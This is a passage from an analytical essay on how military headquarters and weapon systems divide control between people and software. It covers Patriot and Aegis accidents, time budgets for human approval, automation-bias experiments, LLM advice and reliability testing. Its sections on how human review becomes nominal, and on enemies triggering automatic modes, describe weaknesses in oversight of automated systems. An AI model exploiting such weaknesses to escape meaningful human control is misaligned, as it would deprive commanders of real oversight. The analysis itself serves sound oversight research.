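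Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region and enters "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. These rules classify each radar track by its position, speed and course, by whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and by its reply to a friend-or-foe signal. A hypothetical rule might classify an object as a hostile missile if it is approaching through the air at more than twice the speed of sound and gives no friendly reply. The system can then select a weapon and launch it without further human input. The crew should revise the statements whenever the ship moves to a region with different threats.

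In practice, the US Navy requires a person to act before the system fires. It writes this requirement into the doctrine statements and backs it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, which takes a physical key and disables the missile launchers. Combat-system operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. They also did not trust the system to run with a person only supervising it, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact. Montgomery thinks relying on a person as a safeguard is becoming more dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster.

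Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and the army's Patriot have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The Ship Self-Defense System similarly either recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a naval training manual.

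Modes let people settle the difficult judgement in advance, and they give testers only a few arrangements to examine. Alberts reports NATO experiments in which having two well-chosen approaches to command worked almost as well as having three or more, and suggests that two may be preferable given the difficulty of switching. The experiments did not test weapon modes, but the same reasoning probably applies to them.

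Scharre's account of the second Patriot accident in 2003 shows that even two settings can confuse a crew. After a battery shot down a British aircraft on 24 March, the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so making it ready was in effect an order to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The operator either did not know that auto-fire was on or had forgotten.

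The standby order, given in response to the first accident, was itself a reallocation of control. It left the auto-fire setting on, which had no visible effect until somebody pressed "ready". Displaying the warning "making ready will fire" might have prevented the second accident.

### A time budget for missile defence

Whether a person can really exercise control depends on the time left after everything else. Let *W* be the warning time, *D* the time to detect and track the missile, *C* the communication delay, *I* the interceptor's flight time and *U* the time a person needs to understand the case. The margin is

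*M* = *W* − *D* − *C* − *I* − *U*

In the earlier example, the missile lands in eight minutes, tracking takes two and the interceptor needs three. If messages take another 30 seconds, a person has 150 seconds to decide. That is too little for a staff that needs five minutes, but a single officer at the battery might need only 50 seconds. Giving that officer authority to fire would then restore human control without automating anything.

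The officer's margin depends on the circumstances. All these figures are assumptions, and the officer assesses one missile at a time.

| Situation | Time left for the officer | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile; the officer has been following events | 150 s | 50 s | +100 s |
| One missile; the officer must first spend 90 s catching up | 150 s | 140 s | +10 s |
| Four missiles; the officer has been following events | 150 s | 200 s | −50 s |
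| One missile; warning falls to six minutes | 30 s | 50 s | −20 s |

Human control becomes nominal once the margin falls below zero. For one missile and an officer who has been following events, this happens when the warning is shorter than 380 seconds. The officer could still approve a shot with only 332 seconds of warning, because pressing the button might take two seconds. If the warning fell between those two figures, the battery's log would show human approval although nobody had had time to assess the target. The software would then be autonomous in practice, as it is when a crew has a veto but no time to use it.

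ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, proposes a minimum time for human review. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. The paper warns that an operator with less than a few seconds may approve the machine's recommendations without really reviewing them. Exempting time-critical defences is sensible, but a few seconds would not be enough for the officer in the table.

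The least certain figure is the 90 seconds for catching up. Abbass doesn't measure how long this takes, but illustrates the problem with an autopilot that foresees bad weather and hands control to the pilot. In this example, the pilot can get over the surprise, understand the situation and prepare in five minutes, but not in five seconds.

Accidents give some idea of how long people can take to understand a problem. Scharre recounts that Apollo 13's astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the cause of their abnormal instrument readings, although the crew had heard the explosion. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. These equipment faults are harder to diagnose than most radar tracks, so the figures don't transfer directly.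 But if catching up took three minutes instead of 90 seconds, the officer's margin for a single missile would fall from +10 seconds to −80 seconds.

A designer can reduce this delay by having the officer assess some routine tracks even when the software could handle them all. Control can also return to the crew between volleys, when there is time for a briefing, rather than during a volley.

### Does adapting the division improve performance?

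Recent experiments are somewhat encouraging, but they used civilian tasks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), two operators solved Sudoku puzzles while helping robots recover from failures. The whole task took an average of 572 seconds when software assigned the failures adaptively and 633 seconds when it assigned them at random. Adaptive assignment also cut the difference in how long the two operators spent on recoveries from 132 seconds to 34, and they solved puzzles at about the same rate either way.

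A saving of about 10 per cent is useful, but random assignment is a weak comparison. A fixed rule, such as giving the operators alternate failures, might also have evened out the work. The software divided work between two people, so the result provides little evidence about passing control between a person and a machine.

In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people shared a task with a robot and either directed the division of work through a language model or left it to the machine. They finished sooner and spent less time idle when they could direct it. When the machine divided the work alone, only 31 per cent could identify what it based its choices on, 38 per cent could not understand its reasons, and 30 per cent had paid no attention to them. Most of this group would not meet Inagaki's condition for automatic action, that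 operators clearly understand when it will happen. A military crew would have more training but less time to work out why the software had taken over.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* includes two constant-workload policies for comparison, because earlier research suggests that changes in workload can cause stress and fatigue and make people perform worse. A steady, moderately heavy workload may therefore be better than one that keeps changing to match an ideal.

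Some researchers want trust to determine whether a person or a machine performs each function. Abbass proposes software that monitors both and reallocates functions as their trustworthiness changes. The person would take over some functions if the machine were hacked, and the machine would take over some if the person's identity became suspect. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, score each team member on capability, predictability and integrity, which includes staying within legal and ethical limits. A function may then pass from the most capable member to one the others trust more. They tested this with four simulated agents in a maze. The scores rose and fell as intended, but no people took part, and the simulation did not show that the team performed better.

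*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes continuously adjusting the machine's autonomy and making joint decisions that take account of both the person's confidence and the machine's. Its example is a proportionality assessment, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works better than a fixed division of control. It also depends on the machine's confidence being a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. The program that mistook radio silence for an exercise assigned that answer almost complete confidence, so a rule that gives more weight to the more confident partner would have favoured the wrong answer. Continuous adjustment also creates far more settings than testers could examine.

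None of these experiments compares an adaptive division of control with a fixed one in a military task. Until such a comparison exists, a few modes with clear triggers are easier to justify than constant adjustment.

### When the enemy causes the switch

An enemy who learns the rule for switching control can choose whether people or machines are in charge. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour in this way "behavioral hacking". Suppose a battery switches to automatic fire at ten inbound missiles. An enemy can trigger automatic fire by sending ten cheap drones just as the coalition's own aircraft are coming home, or overload the crew by sending nine real missiles and then another nine a few minutes later. Trust-based rules have the same weakness, because an intruder who leaves obvious traces in a working system can make the crew take over shortly before an attack.

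The designer can keep the threshold secret or vary it at random, but an enemy who probes often enough will learn roughly where it is. Limits within each mode, such as the cap on interceptors and the safe corridors described earlier, protect better because they apply whichever mode the enemy triggers. The designer can test the system by assuming that the enemy controls the switch between modes and working out how much harm he could do with it.

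### Rapid switching

A badly chosen threshold can also make control pass back and forth without any action by the enemy. For example, software might take over identifying radar tracks when an officer's workload rises above 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and return the task when the workload falls below 70. If identifying tracks adds 20 points and the officer's other work adds 55, the total is 75 and the software takes over. The officer's workload then drops to 55, so the software returns the task, which raises the workload to 75 again.

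To prevent this, the software should return the function only when the officer could take it without crossing the threshold again. If *L* is the level at which software takes over and *a* is the workload that the function adds, the level for handing it back, *B*, must satisfy

*B* < *L* − *a*

Here the officer's workload would have to fall below 50. A minimum interval between switches would also help. Abbass uses "neglect benevolence" as a measure of the time an autonomous system needs to settle between two successive instructions, and people need time to settle too. If an officer takes 90 seconds to catch up after each handover and keeps control for only two minutes, the officer spends three-quarters of that time catching up.

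### When communications fail

A unit that loses contact with its headquarters can stop, continue with its last order, or act within limits set beforehand. The best default depends on what happens if the unit does nothing and on how quickly its orders go out of date.

| Default | When it works | When it fails | In the air headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Waiting does little harm | The unit is defending something | A strike on another state |
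| Continue the last order | Conditions change slowly | The order no longer fits the situation | Airlift flights already scheduled |
| Act within set limits | Waiting is dangerous, and the unit can check the limits for itself | The enemy has learned the limits, or friendly forces do not know them | Missile defence |

Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Work quotes, a weapon must finish its engagement within the time that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can't ask, so it must stop. DoD's *Autonomy in weapon systems* excludes systems that are not weapons, so a headquarters needs its own rules for software that sorts reports or schedules aircraft.

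Continuing with the last order becomes riskier as time passes. If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s did not find its target, it would search the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the area is about 1,257 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, and the missile may find four times as many other ships in it.

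Similar concerns stopped another American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Work says Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something else to attack.

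Letting a machine act within preset limits is safest where its surroundings make it unlikely to hit civilians or friendly forces. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian vessels at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. An air-defence battery needs more limits because airliners and friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as its targets. Its permission to fire automatically might expire after an hour, or cover only objects heading directly for the site it defends. Pilots also need to know these rules in advance, because headquarters can't warn the battery that they are returning if contact is lost.

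The enemy can jam the link to trigger the default, so losing contact should not by itself give software more freedom. If the battery has a crew, approval can pass first to the officer in charge there. Automatic fire should begin only if the volley is too large, or the warning too short, for that officer to assess the targets.

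## Does human approval stop a bad recommendation?

In the air headquarters, four of the five functions can end with a person approving or vetoing what software proposes. Designers tend to count on that step to catch earlier errors. It works only if the reviewer rejects bad proposals, which requires time to examine the case, information that did not pass through the same software, the skill to interpret it, and real freedom to say no.

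### What a review is worth in numbers

If software gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *k* of those errors, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still go ahead is

*e* × (1 − *k*)

Two systems can both formally require human approval yet let through very different numbers of bad recommendations. If the software gets 20 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets 2 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 14 through.

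The share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on how much time they have. Suppose three reviewers receive 100 recommendations an hour, which gives them 1.8 minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors, they can check only 36 of the 100. If they choose those 36 at random and approve the rest unchecked, they will catch about 32 per cent of all errors on average.

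| Reviewers | Minutes available per recommendation | Share properly checked | Share of all recommendations that are wrong and go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 12% | 1.78% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 36% | 1.35% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 72% | 0.70% |
| 9 | 5.4 | 100% | 0.20% |

Three conscientious reviewers who are short of time catch only slightly more bad recommendations than the reviewer who catches 30 per cent. Hiring six more would fix this but cancel some of the staff savings expected from automation.

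Adding reviewers helps little if they all rely on the same faulty information. Suppose half of the software's errors come from out-of-date entries in a database that the reviewers also consult. Even nine reviewers would then let through 1.1 per cent, and a second, equally careful check against the same database would lower this only to 1.01 per cent. A recent photograph or a telephone call to someone near the target could lower it much further.

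Reviewers also refuse good recommendations. If the careful reviewer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the good ones, the reviewer will refuse 18 bad and 49 good recommendations out of every 1,000. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals are mistakes. A commander who notices this may press the reviewer to approve more, although the 18 correct refusals could matter far more than the 49 mistaken ones. The reviewer's freedom to refuse therefore has to cover mistaken refusals.

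Better software can even let more wrong recommendations through if it makes reviewers less careful. In an invented example, the software's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still go ahead then rises from 0.2 per cent to 0.35 per cent. Some evidence supports this mechanism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

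Software can also influence a decision well before anyone approves it. E-International Relations (2022) gives the example of "decision points" in American military planning. The staff lists in advance the events that would call for a decision and the courses of action the commander could then choose. If software reports whether those events have happened, it helps determine when the commander decides and which options seem relevant.

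### Experiments in which the aid was wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is right. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation has no automation bias but is of no use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

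Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman ran an experiment in 2007 that resembles work in a command post. Eighteen people made targeting decisions in a simulation, using aids that were sometimes wrong. An information aid set out the relevant data, while three kinds of decision aid also recommended what to do. When the aids were fairly reliable, errors by a decision aid reduced accuracy more than errors by an information aid did, probably because people with an information aid still had to compare the options themselves. When the aids were less reliable, errors by either kind reduced accuracy.

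Experts are also vulnerable to faulty automation. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. Aids that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than aids that raised false alarms, although the difference was marginal.

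In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues ranked each experiment's systems by how much they automated, then calculated how strongly this ranking correlated with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34), a pattern they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

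The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where the machine's role went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, with the two correlations at +0.68 and −0.90. This supports a boundary between a machine that informs and one that recommends. But only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 must rest on a handful of them at most, and in most of the 18 the participants were students. "Failure" also meant a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand. Following wrong advice counted instead as a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), for which the correlation was only −0.29. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about taking over from a machine than about refusing its recommendations.

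### Does the trade-off exist in real control rooms?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with crews of licensed operators, who carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance when something failed, and it improved their situation awareness. Elsewhere, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict how people will perform in complex ones.

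Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the power station did not close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but a crew facing a fault needs to know their current values. The operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

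The first objection is convincing, and it matters for command. An enemy's surprise attack is like the broken valve because in both cases something goes wrong in the world while the software may still be working. Jamieson and Skraaning's result gives some hope that automation would help a headquarters in that case, but little evidence about what happens when the software itself recommends the wrong target. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

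### Civilians, cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct.

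Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They did so more often on difficult images and less often if they had done well in practice. People with a middling knowledge of AI relied on the algorithm most, while those who knew very little or a lot relied on it less. A short introduction to AI could therefore increase automation bias before a fuller course reduces it, but the survey did not test this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone in AI.

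Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper gives the rates as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in one place and 14 and 23 per cent in another, but the ratio is similar. On the easier images, when an algorithm contradicted their first answer, the civilians ended up following wrong advice 9 per cent of the time.

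Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better-calibrated trust in algorithms than the civilians, possibly because of their training. But skill at the task could explain much of the difference. In practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice. That would suggest that teaching people to recognise aircraft could protect them at least as well as teaching them about AI.

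The evidence for calibration is also weaker than it looks. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description gave no clue to whether the advice was right. Headquarters staff could respond the same way to a system that had passed its tests but now faced an enemy unlike any in those tests.

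Algorithm aversion can be just as harmful. For example, Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The official investigation supports the narrower claim that the crew misread or ignored accurate data.

### Advice from language models

Language models pose a new difficulty because, unlike older aids, they can produce fluent arguments for a recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such explanations make advice seem more credible. They are often just as convincing when the advice is wrong, so they may not help a reviewer spot the error. Research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that explanations can make people accept correct and incorrect recommendations alike, without improving the joint performance of person and machine.

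*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging cases with help from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such people useful assistance is far from simple. A watch officer who knows that the software is usually right and has to notice when it is wrong is in a similar position.

Richard and colleagues describe how this could develop in a headquarters where an agent continuously reassigns tasks as units' circumstances change. The more changes the software produces, the more each officer must review, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. Officers approve more often as the software improves, but also as approving becomes a habit. If they approve nearly everything, the software is in effect making the decisions. The example is hypothetical, and none of these experiments had serving officers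 review strikes recommended by a current language model.

### What the Patriot crew could know

Several weaknesses combined in the first Patriot accident of 2003. A Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its accident inquiry, which judged the software's criteria for recognising such missiles too broad for the threat from Iraq. The criteria covered many types from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight for them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

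The crew had little independent information to question the symbol. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but a crew that believes a missile is coming has a strong reason not to wait.

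The crew accepted the software's classification, which the missing reply to the friend-or-foe signal seemed to confirm, and they had almost no way to find out that both were misleading. A more sceptical crew with the same equipment might also have fired, so it would be unfair to attribute the decision to automation bias alone.

The standby order that followed did not prevent the second accident, and the Defense Science Board later recommended giving operators more control. The board also observed that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed it. Crews still had to make decisions that depended on that system.

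### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In September 2026, Military Times still cited the 2023 version as the department's requirement.

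The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. According to a 2021 Congressional Research Service report cited by E-International Relations, the government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible so that its meaning could vary with the weapon and the situation. This makes sense for missile defence, where waiting for approval may leave no time to stop the missile. But the directive does not set a minimum time for review or specify what the reviewer must see. It also does not cover software that is not itself a weapon, such as Maven.

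International rules may leave a similar gap. Arab News reports that 128 states agreed on a non-binding text on autonomous weapons in Geneva in early September 2026. The text backs a ban on weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and mandatory human supervision for the rest. Unless the rules define supervision as having enough time and information to judge a recommendation, a state could comply by assigning an overloaded officer to watch a screen.

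### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, said that when AI speeds up targeting, it becomes hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement before a strike.

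Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He pointed out that a small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output. This makes a reviewer's experience with the system less useful, because it may fail on a convoy that looks almost the same as one it handled correctly.

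The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, in Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. This is one story, chosen because it ended well, but it shows what independent information can look like. A program that received only the location, the weapon and the sound of firing would have had no information about the man's expression, and neither would an officer reviewing its output from a distant headquarters.

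The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, came up at the same hearing. Military Times reports that more than 100 of those killed were under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school building was inside the compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

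In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. In September, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and Arab News reported that the United States had not disclosed whether AI played any part. It is therefore not established whether software recommended the target, an old record caused the mistake, or a reviewer missed a warning.

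Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if a person approved this strike, we would still not know what they saw or how long they had to decide. If a target file still listed the school as part of the base, for example, a reviewer could have followed every procedure and approved the strike. In that case, the date of the latest check on the building would have been more useful than another person's approval.

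The public record may not become much clearer. The law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year but not to state whether AI contributed to them. Klasing proposed adding that requirement. In May, the department's inspector general reported that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. Without records that connect recommendations, approvals and outcomes, nobody can calculate how many errors human review catches.

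### Measures that have some evidence behind them

The best-supported change is to show reviewers the data and ask for their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's results favour information aids over decision aids when the decision aids are not fully reliable. *Is That Clear?* also cites experiments in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, though participants liked these designs less. In the air headquarters, an analyst could label a vehicle from the image and only then see the software's label. If the two labels differ, a second analyst could look at the image. This will not eliminate the problem, since participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they saw the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

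Software should show its sources as well as a written justification. *Is That Clear?* describes an experiment which found that sources could help people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on the model. For a proposed strike, the sources might be the original photograph, its date and the name of the unit that last confirmed the target. A reviewer can check these, whereas a well-written justification may only make the case for the strike sound stronger.

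People also seem to stay more alert when they keep part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which a computer either did the whole targeting task or found the target and left weapon release to the pilot. Pilots who kept control of release responded faster to a separate monitoring task than those who handed over the whole task. They also flew more accurately than when they did all the targeting by hand. These results support dividing the work so that the person makes a real choice, but they don't show how often the pilots would have rejected a wrong target.

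Displays that show the automation's state can help when it fails. According to slides on human-automation research hosted by NASA, this transparency reduces the harm by supporting situation awareness. Richard and colleagues agree that it usually helps, but found that some versions increase mental effort or have inconsistent effects. Marking which parts of the air picture are observations and which are inferences is probably worth the effort, but adding ten numbers to every radar track probably is not.

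None of these measures will help much if reviewers are overloaded. Richard and colleagues found that in studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. A designer can limit the flow of recommendations to what the staff can check. Three reviewers spending five minutes on each case can check 36 an hour. At busy times, the headquarters would lose 64 per cent of the software's output unless it added reviewers or let low-risk recommendations go ahead without a full check. Ranking cases by the harm a mistake would do is safer than ranking them by the software's confidence, which may be highest when the situation is unfamiliar. In missile defence, five minutes is often too long, so most of the careful review has to happen earlier, when the commander approves the firing rules.

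Richard and colleagues also recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. The rejection rate alone does not show whether operators are catching errors. If software errs 2 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects 2 per cent of its recommendations, but a reviewer who rejects 2 per cent at random has the same rate and catches hardly any errors. Planting known errors during exercises would show the difference. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors should find about 18, one who catches 30 per cent about six, and the one who rejects at random probably none.

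## How can a division of work be tested before the war it is meant for?

A headquarters can plant errors to measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches. It also needs to know how often people and software fail badly together, and showing that this rate is low takes a very large number of trials.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

If an arrangement fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out, which is roughly

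*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo, a leading company, had claimed 20 million miles at the time.

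Some functions in the air headquarters are much easier to test than others. If the staff assign 500 airlift loads a day, 60 days of peacetime work provides 30,000 trials. Missile defence provides far fewer real trials. The Patriot batteries of 2003 engaged nine missiles, and even if all nine engagements succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (calculated exactly, because the 3/*n* approximation is inaccurate for so few trials). Approving a strike on another state has no repeatable trials.

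The 3/*n* bound also makes assumptions that military tests often break:

- **Testers notice every failure.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that a finding of no harm depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If evaluators spot only half of the bad plans, 30,000 clean trials support a rate of 2 in 10,000, not 1.
- **The trials are independent.** *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what testers can claim when this may be false. In the worst case, if a team runs 300 scenarios 100 times each and the result depends only on the scenario, it has 300 trials and not 30,000.
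- **The trials cover the conditions that matter.** *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the bound also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials include jamming, the bound for a jammed headquarters is 1 in 100.

Testers must also know what the right answer was. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary. Similarly, if a headquarters disperses its aircraft after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the enemy may have seen the aircraft leave and called off the attack. They also show that records that log failures without their type can make software look safer than it is, even when assessors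 try to be cautious. For a missile battery, a single count of "errors" would combine incoming missiles it missed with airliners it fired at.

Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers are certain that a program's failure rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and think the two equally likely. After 3,000 clean trials they can be 95 per cent confident in the lower rate. Under the 3/*n* bound, they would need 300,000 trials to show this. But the result depends heavily on there being only two possible rates. If they had thought a rate of 1 in 10,000 equally likely too, the same trials would leave them only 55 per cent confident in the lowest rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that trials alone cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability, and that any evidence added to them would have to justify very strong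 beliefs before the trials begin.

### Why trials cannot represent a future enemy

Trials are representative only if they contain roughly the same mix of situations as the war. Nobody knows that mix, and the enemy helps decide it. A planning program might fail in only 1 situation in 10,000, when reports from two particular airfields arrive in the wrong order. A random test of 1,000 situations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing this fault. An enemy who discovers it can make the program fail every day by delaying one report each morning. The average failure rate in random trials is therefore a poor guide to how often software will fail against someone who is looking for its faults.

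*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a related circular problem. Developers can resolve their uncertainty about safety only by putting cars on the road, but the uncertainty is too large to justify doing so. The paper proposes combining validation, sound engineering, feedback after deployment and a strong safety culture. A car company that follows this advice at least collects data on the roads where its cars will drive, but a headquarters that uses its software in peacetime does not collect data on the wartime conditions the software is meant for.

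### Antifragility and the chaos team

Simpson and colleagues propose looking for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in random trials. They call the goal antifragility and take five dimensions of it from Taleb and others.

| Dimension | Meaning | In the air headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from shocks | The system remembers what went wrong and uses it | Staff keep every failed plan together with the data behind it |
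| Overcompensation | It prepares for a harsher shock than the last one | After an exercise in which it lost one airfield, it trains for losing three |
| Redundancy | It builds several layers of spare capacity | A second operations room has its own copy of the data |
| Convexity and optionality | It limits losses and stays ready to exploit gains | Planners keep several workable routes open |
| Small-scale experimentation | It accepts small failures in order to learn | Staff try new software on last month's airlift requests |

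A resilient headquarters returns to normal after a shock, while an antifragile one should cope better with the next shock than it did with the last. Simpson and colleagues see antifragility as adding memory, overcompensation and self-inflicted stress to Alberts's agility. They value the information that even extreme events provide, but only if the system survives them, so most lessons have to come from exercises.

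Simpson and colleagues call the source of this stress "chaos generation". A chaos team inside the headquarters looks for extreme or very unlikely scenarios in which the software's predictions fail. A program could do some of this work if its designers rewarded it for every scenario that defeats the system. The team would also borrow from chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered and in which engineers deliberately break parts of a computer network to see whether the service keeps running. Simpson and colleagues want to stress the staff as well as the software, and warn that this would need a large change in military culture.

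They do not work through an example, but one cycle for drafting courses of action might go like this:

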